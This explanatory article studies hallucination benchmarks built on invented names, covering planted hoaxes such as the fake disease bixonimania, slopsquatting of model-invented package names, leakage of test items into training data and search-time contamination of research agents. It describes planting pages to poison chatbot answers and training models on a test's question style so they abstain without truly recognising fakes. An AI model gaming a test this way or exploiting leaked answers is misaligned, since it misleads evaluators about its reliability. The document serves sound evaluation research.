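Dictionaries miss far more words than Dolma does. To estimate how many, Michel and colleagues studied 5.2 million scanned books containing more than 500 billion words. They listed every string without spaces that appeared more than once per billion words in English books around 2000, then checked random samples by hand to estimate how many were numbers, misspellings or foreign words. Excluding those, they estimated that English had about 1,022,000 words in 2000, up from 544,000 in 1900.

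Next, Michel and colleagues divided the words into eight bands by frequency and looked up a sample from each band in the OED and Merriam-Webster's unabridged dictionary. Both dictionaries covered common words very well. But 67% of the sampled words in the rarest band appeared in neither dictionary, and that band held 63% of the vocabulary. They concluded that standard references left out 52% of English words, even without counting proper names. Some of the missing words were easy to understand, such as "deletable" and "aridification", the drying of a region.

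These words are common enough to appear in a large corpus. Dolma v1.7 contains roughly two trillion words, so a word that web writers used once per billion words would appear in it about 2,000 times. Even a word a thousand times rarer would be expected to appear twice and, if its uses were independent, would have an 86% chance of appearing at least once. For single words in general English, absence from Dolma is therefore much better evidence than absence from a dictionary. But Michel and colleagues also estimated that English was gaining about 8,500 words a year, and a corpus that stopped growing in 2023 lacks the newest ones.

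### Machine-written text in newer corpora

Searching more recent text, such as the 2025 crawls, would help, but language models wrote some of it. The wordfreq project, which published figures on how often people use words in many languages, stopped updating them in 2024. Its developer, Robyn Speer, objected that the web was now full of text from language models, which nobody had written to communicate anything and which distorted word frequencies.

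Machine-written text makes a hit harder to interpret. A sentence about "entermolecules" on a page from 2025 might have been copied from a chatbot's reply to a test question. Many hits don't rule this out, because a program can put the same explanation on thousands of pages.

Discarding every name that appears in a recent crawl would also bias the test. Models are most likely to write about the invented names they most readily accept as real, so the remaining names would mostly be ones that are easier to reject.

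Machine-written text also makes zero hits somewhat weaker evidence about human usage. If language models wrote half of a crawl's three billion documents, only 1.5 billion would show what people write, and the rule of three would give a limit of one in 500 million instead of one in a billion. Efforts to keep AI companies from collecting text may weaken that evidence more. In *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, Speer gives a second reason for stopping: tools for collecting text now mostly serve to train generative AI, and people have understandably become defensive. When a newspaper or forum blocks these tools, later corpora lack its text, and a name its readers see every day might have no hits.

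Dolma's age is partly an advantage. Most of its sources end within four months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they contain little chatbot text, and a hit is more likely to come from a person. The 2025 crawls are better for finding out what a recent model may have read, because a model can learn an invented name from a chatbot's explanation as easily as from a person's. They can also reveal names that people have started using since 2023, but someone has to read the passages to check whether a person wrote them.

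## How invented names come into real use

After a tester has searched for a name and found nothing, someone may plant it as a hoax, repeat it from a reference work, cite it as if it were a published paper, register it, or coin it independently. These uses affect a test differently, because a name can appear in many written records without referring to anything real.

| Route | Example | What came to exist | What did not |
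|---|---|---|---|
| Planted publication | "Bixonimania" | The word, and papers about it | The disease |
| Repetition from a reference work | "Brazilian aardvark" | A new name for a real animal | An aardvark native to Brazil |
| Citation | "The art of writing a scientific article" | Hundreds of references | The article |
| Registration | Package names made up by models | Packages with those names | Not always the software the models described |
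| Ordinary coinage | "Vibe coding" | A word in common use | Nothing is missing |

### A disease planted on purpose

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show students how text on the web ends up in chatbots' answers. In early 2024, her team made up bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens. Its symptoms were sore eyes and discoloured eyelids. The first blog post about it appeared on Medium on 16 March. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she said she had spread only a few mentions and had expected some kind of human check to filter them out.

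Chatbots were discussing the disease within weeks. According to Smithsonian magazine, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" in April 2024. Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it.

The team also posted two fake papers on Preprints.org, where researchers can publish work before peer review. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), posted on 26 April, reports that a program detected the disease with 92% accuracy, and then states that "this entire paper is made up". *Bixonimania* (2024), posted on 6 May, describes a trial in which "fifty made-up individuals" spent up to 12 hours a day under a blue lamp. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and the funders include the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation. Both papers give the wavelength of blue light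 as 500–700 nanometres, which actually spans green to red.

The fake papers also make bixonimania look older than it is. Their reference lists include articles about the disease dated 2022 and 2023, before the first blog post about it. A tester who relied on those lists would date the word's first use two years too early.

In November 2024, three dermatologists in India cited the fake trial as real research. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, published in the peer-reviewed journal Cureus, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) examined 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes, a real condition. They described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of it and added that research on the mechanism was under way. Their sentence is an independent use of the word by Wiktionary's standards.

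Osmanovic Thunström believes this citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, since a peer-reviewed journal now named it. That is plausible, but testing it would require comparing how often chatbots treated the disease as real before and after the paper appeared.

The editor-in-chief of Cureus retracted the paper on 30 March 2026. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), identifies three irrelevant references in the paper, one of them to "a fictitious disease", and records that the authors disagree with the decision. Preprints.org withdrew the fake trial eleven days later, almost two years after posting it. The withdrawal page, *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), still lists the fictitious authors.

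Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that in March 2026 ChatGPT told the journal Nature that bixonimania was probably a made-up or fringe label, but a few days later said it was a real disease. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so two replies can't show whether anything had changed in between. A tester would have to ask many times on each date and compare how often the chatbot said the disease was real.

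A joke can enter the medical literature even if its author never planned an experiment. In 2015, a satirical paper described a condition called "ectopia cordis interna". Ten years later, the journal Medicine published a case report about a man who supposedly had the condition, with his heart in his abdomen. Critics believed that the report had copied its images from the satire. The journal retracted the report on 22 August 2025, a week after Retraction Watch wrote about it, along with five others that shared authors with it (Retraction Watch, 2025). Nobody had cited any of the six. Bixonimania's imitators described a disease in general terms, but this report claimed to describe an actual patient, so a tester checking whether the condition was real could easily have taken it as proof.

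### What a control name would have shown

Models also describe invented diseases that nobody has planted online, as some did with Jung and Gonen's medical terms. Copilot's remark that bixonimania was intriguing and rare would fit almost any unfamiliar disease, so it is weak evidence that the blog posts had reached Copilot.

The bixonimania experiment had no control, which would have helped. Suppose the team had made up 20 disease names in the same style, published blog posts about ten of them chosen at random, and asked each chatbot about all 20. If a chatbot described eight of the ten diseases with posts and five of the ten without, the posts would account for about three of the eight. Ten names per group is too few for a precise estimate, but even one unpublished name would have given some idea of how readily each chatbot accepted a fake disease.

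Even without a control, the content of an answer can suggest where it came from. Gemini named blue light as the cause of "bixonimania", which matches the blog posts and which nobody could guess from the name. But this is evidence only if the question did not mention blue light, and Smithsonian magazine notes that some of the team's questions did. The first fake paper contains a better marker, an invented prevalence of one in 90,000. A chatbot that gave this figure unprompted would almost certainly have got it from the paper or from somebody who had read it.

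Questions that described only symptoms provide the strongest evidence. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that when she described pink eyelids, the chatbot would suggest conjunctivitis or allergies. She would rule these out and mention long hours at a screen and an interest in blue-light glasses, and the chatbot would go through several other conditions before suggesting bixonimania. A model can make up a disease to fit a strange name it is given, but it is very unlikely to produce this particular name from a list of symptoms unless it has already processed text containing it. This is evidence of outside exposure only if the user has not typed the name earlier in the conversation. The exchanges also suggest that the planted text had a limited effect, since the chatbot offered the fake disease only after she had rejected the common diagnoses.

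The speed of the first answers suggests that they came from live search rather than training. The first fake paper went online on 26 April, so the April answers came either before it or within four days of it. The blog posts were then less than seven weeks old. Developers usually need months to collect text, train a model and release it, whereas a search engine can find a new page within days. Tangermann dates the first answers to some weeks after the papers, but that would still leave very little time for training. Osmanovic Thunström had designed the hoax to reach training data through Common Crawl, but a chatbot that can search the web can find the pages without that archive.

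### A nickname that spread from Wikipedia

The coati is a long-nosed relative of the raccoon that lives in the Americas. In July 2008, Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student from New York, added to Wikipedia's article on the animal that it was also known as the Brazilian aardvark. He had mistaken some coatis for aardvarks on a trip to Brazil, and the edit was a private joke. Eric Randall told the story in The New Yorker in 2014.

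The name then appeared on hundreds of websites, in The Independent and the Daily Mail, and in a book from the University of Chicago Press. Randall found no mention of it online from before the edit. By 2014, Wikipedia's article cited a 2010 piece in The Telegraph to support the nickname, although the newspaper had probably got it from Wikipedia. The cartoonist Randall Munroe has called this kind of loop "citogenesis".

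In this case, the animal already existed and only the name was new. The later uses are real even though they share a source, because every word starts with somebody, and a journalist who calls a coati a Brazilian aardvark is using the name to convey a meaning. But ten newspapers that copied one edit provide no more evidence than the edit itself that Brazilians traditionally use the nickname.

If a tester had invented "Brazilian aardvark" in 2007, a model that explained it as another name for the coati would have been making that up. By 2014 the same explanation was correct. A claim that the name came from early Portuguese settlers would still be a hallucination, so a grader would have to score the meaning and the origin separately, as with the badger proverb.

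The fake dictionary entry "esquivalience" spread much less. One likely reason is that few people need a word for avoiding official duties, while journalists who write about coatis often want a second name for the animal.

### References to papers that nobody wrote

The publisher Elsevier used a made-up article to show authors how to format a reference list. The article was "The art of writing a scientific article", by Van der Geer and two co-authors, dated 2000. In 2017, Anne-Wil Harzing, a management professor who studies citation data, reported that almost 400 papers had cited it. Most were conference papers whose authors had probably forgotten to delete the example from the template. Citation databases recorded each of these references even though the article did not exist.

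Language models can produce such references in much larger numbers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early test by Walters and Wilder, who asked two models to write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had made up 55% of its references, and GPT-4 18%. Many of the fakes combined real researchers' names with invented titles.

These rates concern what models write, and careful authors should catch some of the fakes. To find out how many get through, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Their program looked for each title in two large catalogues of research, then searched Google Scholar for the titles it hadn't found. A search like this always misses some real works, because the program misreads a title or the catalogues lack it. The team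 therefore treated the failure rate up to late 2022, before language models came into wide use, as the normal level of error and counted only failures above it as hallucinated references.

The table gives this excess as a share of all references in August 2025.

| Archive | Contents | Estimated share hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in physics, mathematics and computing | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% |
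| SSRN | Preprints in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central | Published papers, mainly in medicine and biology | 0.27% |

If these trends continued to the end of the year, the four archives would have gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. The method can't identify which individual references are fake, and other changes after 2022 could have added to the excess, such as more citations of works that the catalogues cover poorly. But fields whose abstracts showed more signs of machine writing also had more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44), which supports language models as the main cause.

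Peer review removes few of these references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to publication, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions. Most of the affected papers contain only a few fakes among many real references, so a tester can't avoid the problem by ignoring obviously bad papers. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) mentions an extreme case, a paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

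A non-existent paper can start to look real once enough people cite it. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as genuine if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it consistently. This is a sensible way to avoid wrongly accusing authors who cite an obscure book, but "The art of writing a scientific article", a non-existent paper that is widely cited, would also pass. Their count of fakes is therefore probably too low, because it leaves out those that have spread widely.

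A tester who checks whether a paper exists should therefore give little weight to citations of it. A working link is not enough either, because the audit behind the urinary surgery example found made-up titles with identifiers that led to unrelated papers. The tester has to open the journal at the cited volume and pages, or follow the identifier and compare the title. If the paper isn't there, the label "does not exist" is still correct, however many papers cite it. A model's summary of the paper's findings is then wrong, but its statement that other papers cite it may be right.

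An invented paper title without a journal or date is less likely to stay fictional, because somebody could use it for a real paper, perhaps after a chatbot suggests it.

### Registering a name that a model made up

When language models write code, they sometimes generate instructions to install a software package that doesn't exist. Anyone can then register that name on the package index and control what users download under it. Security researchers use the term *slopsquatting* for registering a name to exploit the model's mistake.

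*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports that between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages that leading 2026 models mentioned did not exist. The model with the lowest rate mentioned invented packages 1,098 times over 39,969 prompts but used only 605 different names, an average of 1.8 mentions per name. Repetition makes registration more likely, since a name that a model suggests only once is of little use to an attacker. People later registered some of the invented names, and at least one package contained malware. Models also still suggested names whose earlier packages had contained malware.

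In late 2023, security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that chatbots kept recommending a Python package called "huggingface-cli", although the package index had nothing by that name. Lanyado registered an empty package under the name, and people downloaded it more than 30,000 times in three months. A test question asking whether the package existed would have become outdated the day Lanyado registered it. But the package did nothing, so a model that described its features would still have been wrong. In another case, the music company Soundslice built a feature that ChatGPT had been describing, which made the description accurate too.

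Higher rates can overstate how often models invent package names. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested coding models that people can run on their own computers. A program that checks whether a package looks genuine flagged 179 of the models' 823 suggestions, or 21.7%. Only about half of the flagged names were missing from the Python Package Index, so about 11% of the suggestions had no package behind them.

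The other half existed, but the program flagged their descriptions as suspicious. *Names Can Hurt* treats them as lookalikes or as names someone registered to catch mistakes. That is too strong for some of its examples, such as "taskgraph", which it attributes to Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, and "haystack", a project that now uses the name "haystack-ai". A model that suggests an old name has outdated information but hasn't necessarily made anything up.

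The fact that a package exists also doesn't prove that a model inspired it. A tester can compare the package's registration date with the date a model first suggested the name. If the package is older, the name was already in use when the model suggested it.

### From a post to word of the year

People also coin words without help from hoaxers or models. On 2 February 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, posted on the social network X about a new way of programming that he called "vibe coding". The programmer tells a language model what to build, accepts what it writes and largely forgets about the code. On 6 November, the dictionary publisher Collins named the term its word of the year. That was nine months after the post and three months before the term could have met Wiktionary's ordinary requirement of uses spanning a year.

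Some people were already letting models write programs without checking them closely before the word for this practice existed. In January 2025, checking whether the practice existed would therefore have given a different result from checking whether the word did.

Suppose a tester had put "vibe" and "coding" together in January, found no earlier uses and added the phrase to a test. A model that explained it as programming by feel would have been interpreting the parts, which is reasonable if the model presents the explanation as a guess. By the summer, the phrase had a narrower meaning, in which a language model writes the code, and nobody could infer that from the word "vibe". A model with a January cutoff and no web search could not have known this meaning. If it claimed in January that programmers commonly used the phrase, it would have been hallucinating. By July the same claim was true,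 but the model would still have had no source for it.

"Vibe coding" is an extreme example, because Karpathy has a very large audience and people were looking for a name for what they were doing. A phrase from an unknown blogger would usually spread more slowly, if at all.

### How many new words survive

Many new words disappear. The linguist John Algeo searched later dictionaries for words that Britannica's yearbooks had listed as new between 1944 and 1976, and reported in 1993 that more than half were missing. Editors had already judged these words worth recording, so the survival rate for all coined words is presumably much lower.

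Whether a new word lasts matters less to a tester than to a lexicographer, because a model can learn a word from text written during a single summer of use. The tester therefore needs to know how often invented names come into use at all, even briefly. Dictionary survival rates can't be used to work this out, because they leave out the much larger number of possible names that nobody ever used.

Jung and Gonen's web search flagged 4.6% of their sampled items as existing, about three years after most of Dolma's sources end. If all of those names had come into use during the three years, and the search had found every such name, the rate would be about 1.5% a year. The true rate is probably well below this, because some of the flagged names must have been in use already. The earlier Chao1 estimate suggests that at least 3.9% of the names that passed the Dolma search were already in use, which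 would be enough to explain most of the flagged items without any new coinage.

PhantomBench has 62,411 items, so if 1.5% became stale each year, about 940 items would be affected annually. Even at a tenth of that rate, about 94 would be. Items with natural-looking names would become stale more often, because those names are the most likely to come into real use.

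## How test names reach the models being tested

An invented name can reach the models it was meant to test even if it stays out of real use for years, because publishing the test puts the name online. Developers collect text from papers, datasets and news stories to train later models. A model that searches the web while it answers may find the same pages within days of publication. The effect on a model's score depends on whether it treats the name as real, identifies it as a known fake, or identifies questions of this kind as tests.

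### From a paper to the training data

Jung and Gonen warn that a fixed set of invented concepts "might eventually appear in future training data". Their paper itself adds little risk because its main table of examples prints only 25 of the 62,411 names in PhantomBench (0.04%). A model that had learned all 25 would get almost the same hallucination rate as one that had learned none. The dataset is a much bigger risk because it contains every name, and they say they will release it on publication.

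Other tests have already leaked this way. Bang and colleagues concluded that TruthfulQA, a popular set of questions that test whether models repeat common misconceptions, is no longer a useful challenge because training data now include it. To protect HalluLens, they generate new names each time they run the test, but the examples in their paper will stay online.

A name in a paper's abstract spreads further than one in a table, because many sites copy abstracts. For *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 and Llama-1 extra training on made-up statements. The abstract includes one of these, that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies". The copies on the NeurIPS conference site and in the index ML Anthology both include Hawthorne, but the first also has an example about the German chancellor Olaf Scholz, while the second uses the cosmonaut Valentina Tereshkova instead.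 A program that removes only exact duplicates from a training corpus would keep both versions, so the corpus would contain Hawthorne's name at least twice.

The abstract calls the statements fictitious, but people who discuss a paper don't always repeat such warnings. In one online discussion, a commenter gave a model the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", which uses another name from the experiments, without any warning. A later model that read only this sentence would have no evidence that it was fictitious.

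### Do later models recognise these names?

Weak evidence suggests that publishing a test question changes how later models answer it. Berglund and colleagues also asked about real people. GPT-4 was right 79% of the time when asked to name a celebrity's parent, but only 33% of the time when given the parent's name and asked for the child. One example was Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Zero To Mastery's *Exercise*, part of an online course, says newer models probably get the question about her right and hints that the paper is now in their training data. That is plausible, but newer models may also have been trained on more text about Tom Cruise or be better at such questions.

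An invented name would give cleaner evidence, since a model has few other places to learn it. A good candidate is "Michael Batkin", which Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) used as an unfamiliar name to compare with the basketball player Michael Jordan. Claude 3.5 Haiku normally declined to answer questions about Batkin, but when researchers changed its internal activity, it claimed quite consistently that he played chess. News coverage then repeated the name, and IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes Batkin as "a made-up figure".

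If a later model without web search described Michael Batkin as a chess player unprompted, it would probably have learned this from an account of the experiment. A model that linked Uriah Hawthorne to "Abyssal Melodies" without a hint would almost certainly have been trained on text about the paper. Nobody seems to have published a check of either name on later models.

User reports suggest that the largest models could pass such a check. People who tried Claude Fable 5 with web search off found that it recognised little-known researchers by name. One user said it could closely paraphrase large parts of a paper with only 11 citations. But some users had to present the question as a guessing game before the model would answer. A model can therefore abstain on a name that appeared in its training data, so abstention is poor evidence that the name never leaked.

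### What a search finds for three HalluLens names

HalluLens prints three invented names in its table of example questions. Web searches in December 2026 found no animal, printer brand or Hong Kong bookshop with exactly these names, but found some real things with similar names.

The results for "Penapis lusitanica" included other species with the same epithet, such as the sponge *Periphragella lusitanica Topsent, 1890*, listed in GBIF, an international species database. For "JetPrintIMIO", the closest result was TakeSpec's *Jetprintco JC01*, a listing for an office printer released in 2025. The listing gives two different print resolutions, so it is not very reliable. For "Storyhouse", the nearest match was Ztoryhome, a real café and bookshop on Hong Kong Island. The South China Morning Post's *Cafe, bookstore, gallery* describes its cat, its upstairs gallery and drinks that come with stories.

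| Invented name | Nearest real name | Label for the invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Penapis lusitanica (animal) | Periphragella lusitanica, a sponge | Mentioned only |
| JetPrintIMIO (printer brand) | Jetprintco, a printer brand | Mentioned only |
| Storyhouse (Hong Kong bookshop) | Ztoryhome, a café and bookshop | Mentioned only |

The labels are "mentioned only" because the HalluLens paper prints the names as examples of things that don't exist. None of the near matches makes an item stale, but Ztoryhome makes the Storyhouse question harder to grade. Ztoryhome was open before HalluLens came out, so a model could have read about it. If a model describes Storyhouse as a café with a cat and a gallery, it has probably confused the two names rather than made the details up.

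The paper could also mislead a later model about Storyhouse. One figure shows a model's false description of the shop near an explanation that the shop doesn't exist. Software that converts PDFs to plain text can jumble the figure's columns and separate the description from the explanation.

### How many exposures does a model need?

Researchers measure how readily models learn from new text by training them on made-up facts. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) most closely resembles ordinary training because it mixed the facts into pretraining. The researchers made up 2,048 facts, such as "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles", and wrote varied documents that restated each one. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions that were not in the training data.

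Models that had not seen the facts scored at about chance. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from 10 to 100 exposures helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The first few documents about an invented name therefore matter far more than the thousandth. As the paper's title indicates, models also often fail to carry knowledge from one language to another, so Swedish news stories about a fake disease might have little effect on what a model says about it in English.

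*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 40 false facts, with between 1 and 500 documents about each. The model believed the facts at a rate of 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. Most of the increase came within the first 100 documents, and even with 500 the model usually didn't believe the facts.

So a model of this size would probably not learn much from a single web page about an invented name. Names may be easier to learn than false facts, though, because a false fact can contradict what the model already knows. Larger models also seem to learn more from rare text, if the reports about Claude Fable 5 are typical.

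Some experiments use much more repetition than a name would get in ordinary training. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), researchers inserted each of 1,320 unusual texts separately into a model's training. For 20 to 40 steps in a row, the inserted text was one of the eight texts the model processed at each step. By comparison, a 650-token page that appears once in Dolma makes up about one part in four billion of the dataset. Results from such concentrated training show what a model can learn from a text, but not how often it would learn a name from a few pages in a large crawl.

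A model may not learn from relevant text in its training data. *Rewriting History* (2025) added documents about particular facts to a model's pretraining data or removed them. Adding documents generally helped the model learn a fact and removing them generally hindered it, but neither worked every time. A tester who finds an invented name in a model's training data still has to check whether the model learned anything about it.

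### Why a published list may teach the wrong thing

How easily models learn about invented things also depends on the form of the text. *FictionalQA* (2025) trained models on realistic documents about fictional events and then questioned them about those events. Training on structured lists of the events and facts improved the answers least, while more varied documents improved them more. A released dataset of invented names is usually a structured list, but a widely discussed hoax such as bixonimania produces blog posts, papers and news stories that describe the same thing in different words, so models should learn about the hoax more easily.

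The order of words in a list may cause a further problem. *The Reversal Curse* found that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". A model trained to complete "the composer of Abyssal Melodies is" might not be able to describe the composer when given only the composer's name. A test's documentation often puts the label first, as in "non-existent animals such as Penapis lusitanica", but a test question starts with the name. A model could therefore read the documentation without learning to reject the name when a user asks about it. This is an inference from experiments on other kinds of facts and would need testing on labels of non-existence.

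If the model remembers the name but not the label, it might do worse than if it had never seen the name. Anthropic found a group of connected features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that make the model decline to answer by default. When the model recognises a name, such as Michael Jordan, another feature suppresses the refusal and lets it answer. When researchers switched on this "known answer" feature for an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, they could make the model invent facts about him.

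The same thing sometimes happens without any intervention. When the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person, that recognition can still suppress the refusal, and the model makes up a plausible answer. A list that repeats an invented name could cause this error if it makes the name familiar without making clear that it is fake. It's unclear how often this would happen, because Anthropic studied one model, now old, and did not test names leaked from a published list.

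### What a model with live search can find

Live search can expose a model to a test published long after its training cutoff. It can also help the model abstain. If a search for an animal called "Penapis lusitanica" returns only other species, that is a good reason to doubt that the animal exists.

When Jung and Gonen asked a search-enabled model to verify whether each name existed, it flagged only 4.6% of them as existing, so such a model can often conclude that a name isn't real. But a model asked an ordinary question, such as "What does this term mean?", might not search at all, or might look for an explanation rather than check whether the term is real.

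Search results can also lead a model to accept an invented name. Planted pages, such as the posts about bixonimania, are the most obvious danger, but real pages with similar names can also mislead a model. For example, a search for Storyhouse might return a detailed article about Ztoryhome, a Hong Kong bookshop, and the model has to distinguish the two slightly different names.

A model may also find the test itself while searching the web, a problem known as search-time contamination. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Tongyi Deep Research, a language-model agent that repeatedly searches the web, reads pages and combines what it finds. They gave it six sets of medical questions and recorded its searches. They looked for search results that pointed to a test's files or to exam sites, pages that contained a question, and pages that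 also contained its answer.

The table shows how often the agent came across the answer.

| Question set | Questions | Questions with the answer found online |
|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 (7.7%) |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical subset | 149 | 3 (2.0%) |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) |

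These counts may be slightly low. A language model classified whether each page revealed the answer, and on Medbullets it found 83.3% of the leaks that people had identified, with no false positives. Wang and colleagues suggest that older tests leak more because more sites have copied them. Age can't be the only reason, since MedQA is a year older than MedMCQA but leaked far less often.

An agent that finds the answer usually uses it. On MedMCQA, the agent was scored as correct 19% of the time at the step when it found a leaked answer, and 79% of the time one step later. Part of this jump comes from the scoring, because Wang and colleagues counted a step as wrong if the agent had not yet made a prediction.

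The effect on overall scores is smaller. Wang and colleagues report that contamination raised scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on Humanity's Last Exam. This figure seems to come from comparing the agent's score on all the questions, 24.8%, with its score on those where the search results showed no sign of the test, 20.8%. But the questions with no sign of the test may have been harder. The agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could have raised its score by two percentage points at most. On MedMCQA, where leaks were much more common, leaving out the questions with leaked answers would lower the score from 87% to about 85%.

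The amount of leakage also depends on the agent. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so it hardly needed those pages. Another agent, Valyu, found no pages containing the answers to the same questions, apparently because it searches selected sources such as the medical database PubMed. But its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, a test whose questions come from PubMed articles. Restricting search to reliable sources helps only if those sources don't contain the test material.

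Wang and colleagues did not test invented names, which could be more vulnerable. Every invented item in PhantomBench has the same correct response, so an agent that finds a name on the published list knows it should abstain, whereas knowing that a multiple-choice question comes from MedMCQA doesn't tell an agent which option to choose. Word order also matters less when a model finds the list through search. Berglund and colleagues found that models can work out "B is A" when "A is B" is in the text in front of them, so the model can connect the name with the label.

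### Learning what a test question looks like

Generating new names prevents a model from passing the test by memorising the old ones, but the test still makes names and asks about them in the same way. HalluLens uses ten standard wordings, such as "I'm curious about the {type} {nonexistent_name}. What can you tell me?", and its paper explains how to make more names of the same kinds. A developer could train a model on similar questions with refusals as the correct answers. The model might then abstain on new HalluLens names because it has learned what the questions look like.

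A model could have a low hallucination rate on new names because it recognises unfamiliar things or because it reacts to the style of the question. To tell which, a tester could ask about rare real species in the standard HalluLens wording. A model that refuses these questions but answers them when they are worded differently is probably reacting to the style.

So far, the evidence that models learn the style of invented-name tests is indirect. *FictionalQA* comes closest to showing this. Training on fictional documents improved the models' answers to questions about them, but some results suggested that the models could be relying on general patterns in the fictional data instead of learning the individual facts. A model trained on many invented names might likewise learn what such names have in common. The stock phrases in LLaDA's refusals on HalluLens also fit this explanation, but they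 could equally come from general training in when to refuse.

In a fairly simple direct experiment, researchers could train one copy of a model on a published list of invented names, labelled as fake, and another copy on unrelated text of the same length. They would then ask both copies about new names, half made with the same recipe as the list and half with a different one. If the first copy abstained more often than the second only on names from the familiar recipe, it would have learned something about that recipe. If it also abstained more often on the other names, the training would have made it more cautious in general.

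The different kinds of exposure affect the hallucination rate in different directions.

| What the model has learned | Which items it affects | Effect on the hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| The name belongs to something real | Leaked names | Up |
| The name is familiar, but nothing else about it | Leaked names | Probably up |
| The name is a known fake | Leaked names | Down |
| Questions in this style are tests | Potentially all of them, including new names | Down |

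These effects can cancel out. Suppose news coverage leads a model to reject ten invented names it used to accept, while copied chatbot answers lead it to accept ten it used to reject. Its hallucination rate would stay the same, even though text about the names had changed 20 of its responses.

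## Finding stale and leaked items and correcting the scores

Bad labels and leaked names can push a hallucination rate in opposite directions. A tester who estimates how many items each problem affects can roughly correct the rate.

### How bad labels change a score

Suppose that a share *s* of the items name real things that a model has read about, and that the model describes these at a rate *a*. Let *h* be its true hallucination rate, meaning the rate on names that really are invented. The test will report

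*r* = (1 − *s*)*h* + *sa*.

If *h* is 5%, *s* is 5% and *a* is 90%, the invented names contribute 4.75 points to the score and the real ones contribute 4.5, so wrong labels on one item in twenty raise the score from 5% to 9.25%.

The error, *r* − *h*, equals *s*(*a* − *h*), so for the same *s* and *a* it is largest for models that rarely hallucinate, as the table shows.

| True rate | Reported rate |
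|---|---|
| 3% | 7.35% |
| 5% | 9.25% |
| 40% | 42.5% |
| 80% | 80.5% |

A name that became real only after a model's training cutoff does not count towards *s*, because describing it is still a hallucination. So *s* differs between models and tends to be higher for newer ones. Suppose 5% of the names appear as real things in a newer model's training data, and 1% in an older model's. If both models have a true hallucination rate of 5% and describe 90% of the real things they know, the newer one will score 9.25% and the older one 5.85%.

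Names that a model remembers as fakes instead lower the reported rate. If the model has memorised a share *c* of the items and always abstains on them, the reported rate falls from the true rate *h* to (1 − *c*)*h*. With a true rate of 40% and a quarter of the items memorised, the reported rate is 30%. This assumes that the model would otherwise have described the memorised names as often as the rest.

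If a test contains both real and memorised items, and no item is both, the reported rate is (1 − *s* − *c*)*h* + *sa*. The two errors cancel when *ch* = *s*(*a* − *h*). For example, if *a* is 90% and the model's true rate is 40%, the score stays at exactly 40% when 5% of the items are real and 6.25% are memorised. With a true rate of 5%, the model would have to memorise 85% of the items to offset the same labelling error.

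### Correcting the score

Solving the first formula for *h* gives

*h* = (*r* − *sa*)/(1 − *s*).

With *r* = 9.25%, *s* = 5% and *a* = 90%, this returns the true rate of 5%. But the answer depends heavily on *s*, which the tester has to estimate:

| Assumed share of real items | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 3% | 6.8% |
| 5% | 5.0% |
| 7% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 0.3% |

Each extra percentage point of *s* lowers the corrected rate by about 0.9 points. The score also limits *s*, because descriptions of real things can't outnumber all the descriptions the model gave. So *sa* is at most *r*, and here *s* is at most 10.3%.

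The standard error of an estimate is the typical size of its chance error. If the tester estimates *r*, *s* and *a* separately, the standard error of the corrected rate follows from

SE(*h*)² ≈ [SE(*r*)² + (*a* − *h*)² SE(*s*)² + *s*² SE(*a*)²]/(1 − *s*)².

Suppose the reported rate comes from 2,000 unchecked items, and the tester checks 500 more names from the same generator by hand and finds that 25 are real. Uncertainty about *s* then contributes 0.9 points to the standard error, *r* contributes 0.7, and *a* contributes 0.3. The combined standard error is about 1.1 points, so the true rate is probably between 3% and 7%.

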